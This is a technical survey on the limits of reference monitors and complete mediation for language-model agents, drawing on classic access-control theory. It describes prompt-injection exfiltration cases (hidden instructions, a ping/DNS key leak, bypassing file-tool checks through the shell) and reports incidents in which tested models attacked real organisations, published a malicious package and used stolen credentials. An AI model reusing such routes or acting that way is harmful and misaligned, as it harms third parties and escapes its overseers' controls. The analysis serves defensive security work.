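# The limits of complete mediation for AI agents whose permitted actions have open-ended effects

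## What a reference monitor guarantees

A reference monitor is a trusted component of a computer system that checks every action a program attempts against a policy and blocks any that violate it. The idea dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted many users to share one computer without reaching each other's secrets. Programs built on language models now write code, send email and change the settings of running systems. Because nobody can be sure what such a model will output, researchers place a reference monitor between the model and its tools. They can then prove some properties of the whole system without knowing anything about the model. These proofs cover actions as they reach the monitor, but many effects of an email or a piece of code occur later, through other programs and people, and it is unclear how far the proofs apply to those effects.

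### Subjects, objects and three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) summarizes the work of an Air Force panel on shared computers. Locks, guards and clearances dealt well enough with outsiders. The panel worried about legitimate users who could write programs, because on the machines of the time such users could alter the operating system that was supposed to restrict them.

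The panel's answer starts from a division of the system into subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can access something else, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access: data, a program, a device, or another subject. A policy is the rule that divides acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and in its simplest form it is a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and in each cell the kinds of access that the subject has to the object (read, write, execute). The reference monitor compares every attempted access with the matrix. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job, with a reason for each:

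1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to be as tamper-proof and as open to analysis as the mechanism itself.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks are correct, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure.

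The HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the time, lacked an adequate reference monitor. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a limited form of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration testers had already broken into it.

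*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the mechanism that implements a reference monitor as only "a device to provide containment of programs in execution", not a model of secure computing. The mechanism relies on the system to identify its users, on somebody to protect the building and the communication lines, and on the hardware to work.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for constant checking into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers reason to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, which saves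 time, because the permission may have been withdrawn since.

Half a century later, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* for applying the same principle to language-model agents. Their design checks every attempt to send a message into or out of the part of the agent that deals with the outside world. Some checks follow fixed rules, while others rely on a policy that the system learns from how earlier tasks turned out. A learned policy can be wrong, and complete mediation ensures only that a check takes place, not that the check is good.

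### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The proposal is usually a tool call, a structured request with a name and arguments, for instance to fetch a page or send a message.

Prompt injection attacks an agent through the text it retrieves. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers. One paper contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them elsewhere before finishing the summary. The model receives the researcher's instructions and the planted ones in a single stream, with no unforgeable marker to distinguish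 them. Training can make the attack succeed less often, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it cannot rule the attack out. They therefore treat the model as untrusted and look to a reference monitor outside it for the guarantee.

### The guarantee as a conditional

An agent's actions reach the reference monitor as boundary events, such as tool calls, file writes and network requests. The monitor guarantees that the sequence of events it allows satisfies the policy, whatever the agent is trying to do, provided that every event passes through the monitor, the monitor is intact, and it applies the policy correctly.

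Bhattarai and Vu give this a compact modern form. Their monitor, the Command Gate, accepts only actions from a finite list $\mathcal{A}$, each with typed parameters. A function $\sigma$ takes the action, its parameters and the context (the requester, the session and the sensitivity of the data) and returns allow or deny. If $\sigma$ allows an action the model proposes, a trusted adapter turns it into a real tool call. They state in Theorem 4.1 that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, or one for which $\sigma$ returns deny. They assume that $\sigma$ is deterministic, that mediation is complete, and that no language model takes part in the decision. They also have to trust the code around $\sigma$, including the parser that reads proposals and the adapters that carry them out.

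The theorem is close to true by definition, because if nothing runs without approval from $\sigma$, then nothing that $\sigma$ refused runs. All the difficulty lies in the assumptions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) spells out its own assumptions at much greater length.

David and colleagues give the example of an agent that a security firm hires out to probe a client's website. The client's terms allow at most 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only with the web methods GET and HEAD, and reports may go only to the operator's dashboard. David and colleagues turn these terms into a contract $C$. An event is admissible if its target is in scope, its type is on the allowed list and not on the forbidden list, the running total stays within budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient. A page on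 the client's site might carry a hidden comment telling the agent to send its findings to evil.com. The agent may well comply, but the monitor denies the request because its target is out of scope, regardless of why the agent made it.

For any finite sequence $P$ of proposed events, let $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ be the events that the monitor lets through. The soundness theorem is

$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C \quad \text{for every finite } P,$$

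which means that the surviving sequence always satisfies the contract. The proof goes one event at a time. An empty sequence satisfies the contract trivially. If the sequence so far satisfies it, a denial leaves that sequence as it was, and an approval adds an event that the monitor has just found admissible given everything before it. So the longer sequence satisfies the contract too. The agent's goals appear nowhere in the proof, which is why the result holds for a hijacked or deliberately hostile model as well as for a well-behaved one.

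David and colleagues checked the formal core in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. What Lean cannot check is whether a real installation resembles the model, and here the list of assumptions gets long:

- Nobody has compromised the monitor, and its code is correct.
- Every effect of the agent within the modelled classes (network, files, running a program) corresponds to an event that describes it correctly.
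- Every such event reaches the monitor before it happens, and cannot happen after a denial.
- The software that extracts events reports every disclosure that the operator has chosen to model.

The requirement to describe every effect correctly is demanding. According to *Tether* (2026), existing monitors for agents are designed on the assumption that actions arrive as structured calls with known meanings, which is hard to guarantee when an agent types commands into a terminal. The theorem also doesn't cover information hidden in the content or timing of allowed events.

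Later guarantees also depend on assumptions, though the assumptions differ. *Trident* (2026) proves in its first theorem that every executed call passes the full root policy, under five assumptions that include complete mediation, truthful tool descriptions and a trusted channel for human approval. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its monitor admits a call only if a policy written in Lean allows it. The paper concludes from this that an agent cannot cause a change the policy denies, provided that the monitor's picture of the environment is accurate and every consequential call goes through the monitor.

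### Correct by which policy?

A monitor that "decides the policy correctly" does so only for the policy as written. In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent has to send the public fields of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The first policy checked that the text was public, that the address was Alice's and that this was the only attempt. It would also have allowed any other public text, because it didn't require the text to come from the tool that removes the report's private fields. Adding that rule still let through an attacker's document run through the same tool, so the policy also needed a rule about the tool's input. The monitor enforced each version of the policy correctly, but it could not enforce a missing rule. *Kairos* (2026) notes that whether an effect is authorised often depends on intent that nobody can specify to the monitor in advance.

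Sankar and colleagues ran five language models of different sizes on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With it they carried out none, as the theorem requires. The researchers also used another language model as a fallible judge to look for breaches of the original policy, which is in ordinary English and covers more than the Lean rules do. The judge flagged 9.7% of the episodes without the monitor and still flagged 5.6% with it. The second figure should be treated with caution, since the judge can overlook evidence that the monitor uses, and for one of the five models it was grading its own work.

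A stricter policy prevents more attacks but can also block legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, built around prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of those tasks needed the agent to change something. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks needed no changes, the monitor did not reduce success on them.

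### Authorization security and overall safety

Even if the policy is exactly what its writers meant and every assumption holds, harm is still possible. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means preventing actions that the user or the context does not permit, from overall safety, which means preventing all harmful outcomes, including those that result from permitted actions. They give the example of someone who has permission to send email and sends a harmful one, which the architecture they propose does not prevent. They claim that a deterministic monitor is necessary for authorization security but not sufficient for overall safety.

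The distinction is older than AI agents. Butler Lampson remarked in 1973 that harm remains possible after a system has prevented all unauthorised access. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a taxpayer who gives income figures to a tax adviser and wants to stop the adviser passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Checking the adviser's access does not prevent this, and they found that systems able to restrict the use of released information were rare and incomplete. *HGC* (2026), which describes a scheme for keeping control when a company switches between agent providers, acknowledges that its safety properties do not control what an approved provider does with data it has already received.

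### An office agent, and the argument

For example, an office agent at a small manufacturer might be allowed to commit code to the repository of the firm's order-tracking program, email one supplier at one address, and edit the deployment configuration, the file that sets how the program runs. A monitor checks that each action uses the right repository, address or file. We assume that the monitor meets all of Anderson's requirements.

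One afternoon the agent commits a clean-up function that deletes order records under certain conditions, emails the supplier to send deliveries to a new warehouse, and edits the configuration so that the nightly backup no longer runs. The cause may be a planted instruction or an honest mistake. The policy permits all three actions, so the monitor allows them. That night a build server runs the new code using the server's own database access, and the next morning a clerk at the supplier redirects a shipment.

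The code, the email and the configuration are artifacts, which are things the agent produced that something else later acts on. The deleted records and the redirected shipment are downstream effects, which an action causes through other programs, people or agents after the monitor has allowed it. The firm could add a rule against changing the backup setting, and the monitor would enforce it. The following argument gives reasons to doubt that the firm could keep adding rules until no harm of this kind was left and still have a useful agent.

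1. The guarantee covers only boundary events. It applies to the commit, the email and the edit, and not to what the build server or the clerk does next.
2. An agent can bring about more than it may do directly. Its permission covers the repository, the mailbox and the file, while its authority, meaning everything it can cause, extends to the database and the shipment.
3. A policy about later effects often cannot be decided from the events so far. When the email goes out, the record of events is the same whether the clerk will telephone to confirm the new address or simply change it.
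4. A checker often cannot tell from an artifact what it will do. Somebody who reads the clean-up function may be unable to work out which records it will delete once it runs on real data.

Therefore complete mediation does not exclude harm through permitted actions.

A monitor can enforce a policy about downstream effects, such as refusing any commit that will lead to lost records, only if it can predict those effects from the history of events or the code in front of it. Such a policy is the natural reply to the claims about boundary events and authority, but the claims about undecided policies and unreadable artifacts imply that the monitor often can't make that prediction. Both claims are qualified with "often" because a rule at the boundary can prevent an effect that follows reliably from an event, as the missing backup follows from the edited setting. A monitor could also prevent all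 of the harm in the example by refusing every commit, email and edit, so the conclusion applies only to agents that keep some permission to act.

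## Where the monitor stands and what it can see

A monitor's guarantee covers only boundary events, and which events those are depends on where the monitor stands. It can stand between the model and its tools and check tool calls. It can stand in the operating system and check system calls, the requests a running program makes to the kernel, the core of the system, for a file, a network connection or another program. Or it can stand at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds the agent and everything it runs, and check what enters and leaves. A monitor in any of these places can check every event that reaches it and still miss something that a monitor elsewhere would catch.

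### One script at three boundaries

Suppose the firm also lets its agent run scripts so that it can test code before committing it. The agent writes and runs a script, check.py, which tests the clean-up function on a copy of the order database and saves a short report. The script also posts the firm's customer list to an outside address, because the agent has read a web page with a planted instruction.

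When an agent writes a script and runs it, a monitor at the tool-call layer receives two events, a request to write some text to check.py and a request to run it. If the policy allows both, the monitor can't check what the script does, because all of it happens inside the second event. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The access checks sit in individual tools, so mediating every call to the file tool does not mediate all access to files. When the file tool refuses to write a file, the agent can still write it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

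Allowed commands can also do more than their names suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which a prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that tests whether another machine responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before ping. Ping looks up the other machine's name on the network, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Some tools also have effects that their descriptions omit. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that writes a file as described but also reports the size of the text to a metrics service, which nobody could discover from the tool call.

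In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present a tool-layer monitor whose guarantee holds only if it intercepts every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. A monitor in this position works well against attacks that go through the tools. On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, theirs cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, although success on legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

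A monitor at the system-call layer can see check.py open the copy of the database, write the report, open the customer list, connect to the outside address and send data. It sees these events whichever tool started the script, and a rule against unknown addresses would stop the leak. But this monitor, too, is only as complete as its list of paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a monitor inside the kernel, withdraws an earlier claim to mediate all of 123 paths. A recount found 59 paths from agent to system, 43 of them mediated. The monitor fully mediated the functions and tools that the design offers to agents, but six system-call paths still had no check.

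*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes forcing a tool's network traffic through a gate, either by giving the tool a private network with no outside route or by checking its network calls in the kernel. Neither method covers a file that the tool writes to a shared folder and another program then acts on. The firm's build server acts on the agent's commits in much the same way.

*Kairos* puts its monitor at the edge of the virtual machine because the upload produces an event there, whatever program sends it. Opening the customer list happens inside the machine, so it produces no event at that boundary. Anyone who claims complete mediation therefore has to specify the interface at which it holds.

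### The semantic gap

If the firm puts the monitor as low as possible, it will record events that carry little information about what the agent is doing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. In its hypothetical example, an agent sets out to tidy some code but inserts a backdoor after reading a malicious page. A monitor at the tool layer records a successful call to execute a script, and a monitor at the system layer records a process writing to a file. Tidying the code without inserting a backdoor would leave the same two records.

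A single system call can serve several purposes. Adam and colleagues point out that programs use "write" to save a file, send data over a network and pass data to another program. Encryption also hides the web methods that the contracts of David and colleagues include rules about, so their monitor has to stand where web requests are unencrypted, such as in a wrapper around the tool or a suitable proxy.

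Ordinary computers enforce different rules at different layers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a kernel that controls which files a browser may write, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns an instruction in English directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between where a rule like "do not share sensitive data" has a definite meaning.

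Some designs try to combine the two views. AgentSight intercepts the model's messages and the kernel's events, then links them by timing, by matching file names and commands, and by tracing which process started which. A second language model reads the result. In one test, the software condensed an attack from 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised it. But AgentSight only observes, and the second model can be wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a stricter design that evaluates the purpose of a tool call, draws up a list of permitted system calls from that, and installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts. A malicious tool then can't go beyond the list, but it can still misuse whatever is on it. If check.py legitimately needs the customer list and the network, the kernel will allow both.

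### Requested effects and real effects

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a condition that a monitor has to meet wherever it stands. For an action $a$, let $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ be the set of effects that the monitor has verified in the request. Let $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ be the set of effects that $a$ really has when it runs in state $S$, where the state includes the agent's tools, memory and settings. The condition is

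$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a).$$

Everything that happens must be among the things the monitor verified. Once this holds, the guarantee follows quickly. Let $B$ be a ceiling on effects that the user fixes at the start, and $P_t$ the effects allowed at time $t$, which the monitor always keeps within $B$. The monitor admits an action only if $\mathrm{Req}(a_t) \subseteq P_t$, so

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t,a_t) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a_t) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B.$$

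If mediation is complete, every protected effect comes from an admitted action, and so no protected effect falls outside the ceiling.

The monitor can enforce the second and third inclusions by comparing sets. The first is a claim about the world, and it is easy to break. Suppose check.py reads the database address from the configuration file, which points to the test copy. The monitor verifies that the script will change the test copy and write a report. The agent then edits the configuration, as the policy allows, and the address now points to the live database. The command, the script and $\mathrm{Req}(a)$ are unchanged, but $\mathrm{Eff}(S,a)$ now includes deleting real orders.

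Zhang and Zhang use a similar construction to prove that a monitor needs an accurate enough picture of the state. In their example, an agent is allowed to edit a repository and run tests. Its software reloads its settings and gains a networked service, but nothing informs the monitor. When the agent tries to run the tests, the monitor applies its rule correctly to an outdated picture, finds no network effect, and allows the action. The test output then goes to the new server. Running the tests $k$ times produces $k$ forbidden transmissions, so the damage has no limit. They suggest several ways to keep the monitor's picture accurate enough, including system-call monitoring and code analysis, but the paper is a formalization and they don't test any of them.

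Whether the condition holds for the office agent's commit depends on whether the build server's deletion of records that night counts as an effect of the commit. If it does, the condition fails, because the monitor verified only a change to the repository. For it to hold, $\mathrm{Req}$ would have to list everything the build server might do with any code it receives, and the firm would have to accept that whole list or refuse the commit. If the deletion doesn't count, the condition holds, but the theorem doesn't cover the deletion. The firm gets no assurance about its records in either case.

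### Check-to-use gaps

The information a monitor checks can change before the system acts on it. System-call monitors had this problem long before AI agents existed. To open a file, a program gives the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored. Suppose the monitor reads a harmless name there and approves the request. Another thread of the program can then replace it with the name of a protected file before the kernel reads it, so the kernel opens the protected file. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The remedy is to ensure that the kernel uses the same data the monitor checked, for instance by having both read a copy of the name that the program cannot change.

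With agents the gap can be much longer, since the model may read a file or a web page, reason about it, and act on it several steps later. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a language model to examine every ordered pair of tools and mark those that could form a vulnerable check and use. At run time the software stops such a sequence or replaces it with a single fused tool that leaves no time between the steps. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures combined with prompt rewriting modestly reduced the rate of such flaws, from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Fusing requires control of both steps, so the firm can't fuse its agent's email with the clerk's decision the next morning.

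### Inferring actions from system calls

*Tether* addresses both the semantic gap and the problem of unpredictable scripts by running each command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. The command runs in a sandbox where its changes to files go to a temporary layer.
2. The software records the command's system calls and holds its outgoing network requests at a proxy.
3. It translates these into a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are eleven kinds, such as read, copy and upload.
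4. A policy written in Lean checks the sequence. If the policy allows it, the file changes become permanent and the requests go out. Otherwise the software discards them.

The policy relies on information-flow labels, which are tags that record data's source or sensitivity and limit where it may go. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy carried the "sensitive" label over to the report. Tether can't follow data inside a process, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

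The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system-administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, along with 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as a judge, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Both versions failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, where observing system calls should help most.

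Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands like a text search across the whole disk. Such a search opens every file, including secret ones, and the system calls don't show whether the agent used their contents. This is another instance of the semantic gap, which the Tether paper describes as a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

The perfect score applies only to runs whose actions all took place in the foreground and were of a kind Tether could record and model. It doesn't cover background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block them altogether. It also doesn't cover attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as a malicious change to a file the agent may edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would require someone or something to judge the content, which no formal monitor can do.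 The office agent's clean-up function is one example. The false-alarm rates may also be higher in practice, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones.

The translation from system calls to abstract actions is one more thing to trust. When the researchers tested an early version of Tether against an adversarial agent, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. Two versions later, none of the agent's attacks succeeded.

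### When a channel is open

All these guarantees assume that the builders have found every channel. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when that assumption was false. The company had been testing its Claude models on exercises in which the model must break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. Some of the models were therefore able to attack real organisations without first having to escape the test environment.

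Neither company noticed until July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. So even in hindsight it was hard to tell which runs had that access. A monitor can't flag traffic that never reaches it, but Anthropic thought two other safeguards might have caught the problem: testing every route to the internet before the exercises began, and reading the logs.

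In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

A channel can also run through a service that the agents are supposed to use. In another incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents had access to a shared service for fetching software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that they used it to send arbitrary requests to the internet and to communicate between sandboxes. The paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation, and argues that it calls for better boundaries and doesn't prove that containment is hopeless. That seems right, but a better boundary would have to cover everything such a service can do on an agent's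 behalf.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. A monitor on the outgoing connection could have refused the upload, but once the package was public, the monitor could not have prevented the installations, because they took place on other people's machines.

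## What an agent may do and what it can bring about

The PyPI upload let Claude Mythos 5 run code on machines it had no direct access to, so its authority exceeded its permission. How useful a monitor's guarantee is depends on the size of this gap and on whether good design can narrow it.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause indirectly, through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, two programs on a Unix system are called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, the file that lists the system's accounts, but Bob does not. Alice may also send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the file's text. Bob now has the authority to read the file, although he never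 had permission to read it.

Bob's authority comes from two permissions (Alice may read the file, and Alice may talk to Bob) and from Alice's behaviour. If she stops sending copies, Bob loses the authority even though no permission has changed. A reference monitor that checks each access against the access matrix would allow every step, because the matrix records only permissions.

Miller and Shapiro add that permission, unlike authority, is relative to a frame of reference. The script check.py has different permissions at the tool layer and the system-call layer, but it can cause the same effects wherever the firm puts its monitor.

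The distinction between what an agent may do and what it can bring about is adapted from Bishop and Snyder (1979). *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* separates two ways of acquiring information. In de jure acquisition, a user gets the right to read a file and uses it. In de facto acquisition, the user gets the information, usually with somebody's help, and may never get the right. For instance, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox file. Baker asks Charlie to copy the contents there, then reads them. If a third user, Abel, is entitled to take over Baker's right to read the mailbox, Charlie has made the contents available to Abel too, perhaps believing that only Baker would see them.

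Bishop and Snyder use "authority" for a direct right, which Miller and Shapiro later called "permission". Bishop and Snyder's model also covers only the movement of information, whereas Miller and Shapiro's "authority" includes any effect, such as the deletion of a record.

### The configuration case as a graph

Suppose the firm keeps the deployment configuration in the repository with the code. Every night the build server reads the repository, carries out the steps that the configuration lists, and writes a report back to the repository. To put a new version into service, the server needs the production secrets, which include the password to the live database. The permissions are as follows:

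| | Repository | Production secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | none |
| Build server | read, write | read |

The agent is not allowed to read the secrets, but it may edit the configuration, so it could add a step that copies the password into the report. The server would run the step that night, and the agent could read the report in the morning.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound a program's authority. One of them, the arrangement-only bound, uses only the permissions and assumes that any program might do anything its permissions allow. It can therefore reliably rule out an effect, but it cannot confirm that a program could cause one.

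Bishop and Snyder supply rules for computing such a bound. They divide the graph into subjects, which are active, and objects, which are passive. Two of their four rules are enough here. By the "post" rule, if one subject can read an object and another subject can write to it, information can pass from the writer to the reader. By the "spy" rule, if one subject can read from a second, and the second can read something else, the first can get that too. With solid arrows for permissions and dashed arrows for possible transfers, the calculation is

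$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\,r\,} \text{repository} \xleftarrow{\,w\,} \text{server} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{agent} \dashrightarrow \text{server},$$

$$\text{agent} \dashrightarrow \text{server} \xrightarrow{\,r\,} \text{secrets} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{agent} \dashrightarrow \text{secrets}.$$

So the bound on the agent's authority to learn the secrets is "maybe". In general, Bishop and Snyder prove that information can get from $q$ to $p$ under their rules exactly when $p$ may read $q$ directly or a suitable path runs from $p$ to $q$. At every step of such a path, a subject either reads from the next point or writes to the previous one. Two passive objects in a row block the path, since neither can pass information on. An algorithm can check for a path in time proportional to the size of the graph.

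The firm could stop the server from writing to the repository. That breaks the path, so the bound on whether the agent can learn the secrets becomes "no", as long as the graph includes every channel. If the build steps can also reach the internet and the agent can read web pages, the bound is "maybe" again.

Protecting the order records is harder. Bishop and Snyder show that swapping "read" and "write" in their rules gives the rules for sending information the other way. The agent writes to the repository, the server reads it, and the server can write to the live database. The bound on the agent's authority to change order records is therefore "maybe", with or without the report. To get a "no", the firm would have to block the server's access to either the agent's commits or the database, and then the server couldn't deploy the agent's work.

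### What the firm would have to know about the build server

A tighter bound requires facts about what the programs in between do. Miller and Shapiro call such a bound partially behavioural, and their main example is a small program called a caretaker. Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, another program, but only for a while. She gives him a caretaker that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. The permissions alone would allow the caretaker to give Bob direct access to Carol, and switching it off would then not end his access. But the caretaker is only a few lines long, so anyone can read it and check that it never does this.

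Bishop and Snyder's graph can represent such knowledge, because they let the user decide which parts of the system are active. They note that a program known not to pass information on might count as passive. If the firm could mark its build server as passive for this reason, the graph would have no path from the secrets to the agent.

To justify that, the firm would need to know that the steps in the configuration run somewhere without access to the secrets, that the program which does use the secrets takes its instructions from a place the agent can't edit, and that nothing derived from the secrets ends up in the report. None of this is true in the example. The firm knows that its server carries out whatever steps the configuration lists, but this doesn't help because the agent can write the steps. Facts about an intermediary tighten the bound only if they stay true whatever the agent sends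 it.

The firm can make these facts true by rebuilding the server, which would protect the password, and many firms would be wise to do so. The order records would still be exposed to the clean-up function, which needs no password of its own because the deployed program already has access to the database. To protect the records, the firm would need to know what the committed code does.

*Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) presents a tool that helps with this analysis. Given a model of interacting programs, it checks whether the behaviour of the trusted ones is restricted enough to guarantee safety. If it isn't, the tool lists alternative restrictions that would be enough and would still let the programs do their jobs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) gives formal definitions for a small programming language and distinguishes what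 a program can cause now from what it might be able to cause eventually.

### When nobody can compute the bound

The permissions in the firm's graph are fixed. In many other systems, programs can pass permissions on or create new files and programs, so we have to ask where a permission might end up. A famous result shows that this question can be unanswerable, but people often overstate what the result proves.

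Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, model a system as an access matrix and a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A command leaks a right $r$ if it enters $r$ in a cell that didn't contain it. A configuration is safe for $r$ if no sequence of commands starting from it leaks $r$. Theorem 2 of the paper is that it is undecidable whether a given configuration of a given protection system is safe for a given right, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

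The proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject for the next cell. The rights a subject has to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. The commands carry out the machine's moves. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will.

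Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for some individual systems, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting configuration. They proved that safety is decidable when every command performs only one operation, but they considered that restriction too severe to be realistic. Safety is also decidable when no command can create subjects or objects, though deciding it is probably very slow. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired errors in two of the original paper's supporting arguments, but the main theorem still holds. They also proved that the more practical question, whether a particular subject can ever get a particular right to a particular object, is undecidable in the same model.

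According to Miller and Shapiro, the theorem by Harrison and colleagues shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, but readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide safety. Harrison and colleagues themselves said that the theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

The standard counterexample to the misreading is the take-grant model, a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, describes how an algorithm can decide the model's safety in linear time. The model has four rules for changing permissions. If $x$ has the "take" right over $y$, it can acquire any right that $y$ has. If $x$ has the "grant" right over $y$, it can give $y$ any right of its own. A subject can also create new subjects and objects, and remove its own rights.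 Bishop and Snyder combined these rules with their rules for de facto transfer, and testing whether information can get from one point to another still takes linear time.

The theorem is a warning to people who design permission systems, but the claim that authority exceeds permission doesn't depend on it. For the office agent, an algorithm computes the bound almost immediately, but the result is inconclusive.

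Harrison and colleagues' test was similarly too pessimistic. It would report a leak whenever the owner of a file could give others access to it, which is nearly always. They suggested deleting the owner from the matrix before running the test, along with any other "reliable" subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. But deleting a subject means assuming that it does nothing. If the firm deleted its build server because the server had always been reliable, the test would wrongly report the secrets as safe.

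### The confused deputy

The build server holds its own secrets and takes instructions from someone who isn't allowed to use those secrets. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described the general problem through what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users of the system could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

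Complete mediation worked here. The operating system checked the request against the compiler's permissions and correctly allowed it. The user had no permission to write to the billing file but had the authority to destroy it, because the compiler had permission and would write to any file the user named.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He considered the obvious patches. The compiler could be barred from writing output to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could check for the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. The company added a way to switch between the two sources, then found that some applications needed more than two.

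He preferred capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not trick the compiler into writing there.

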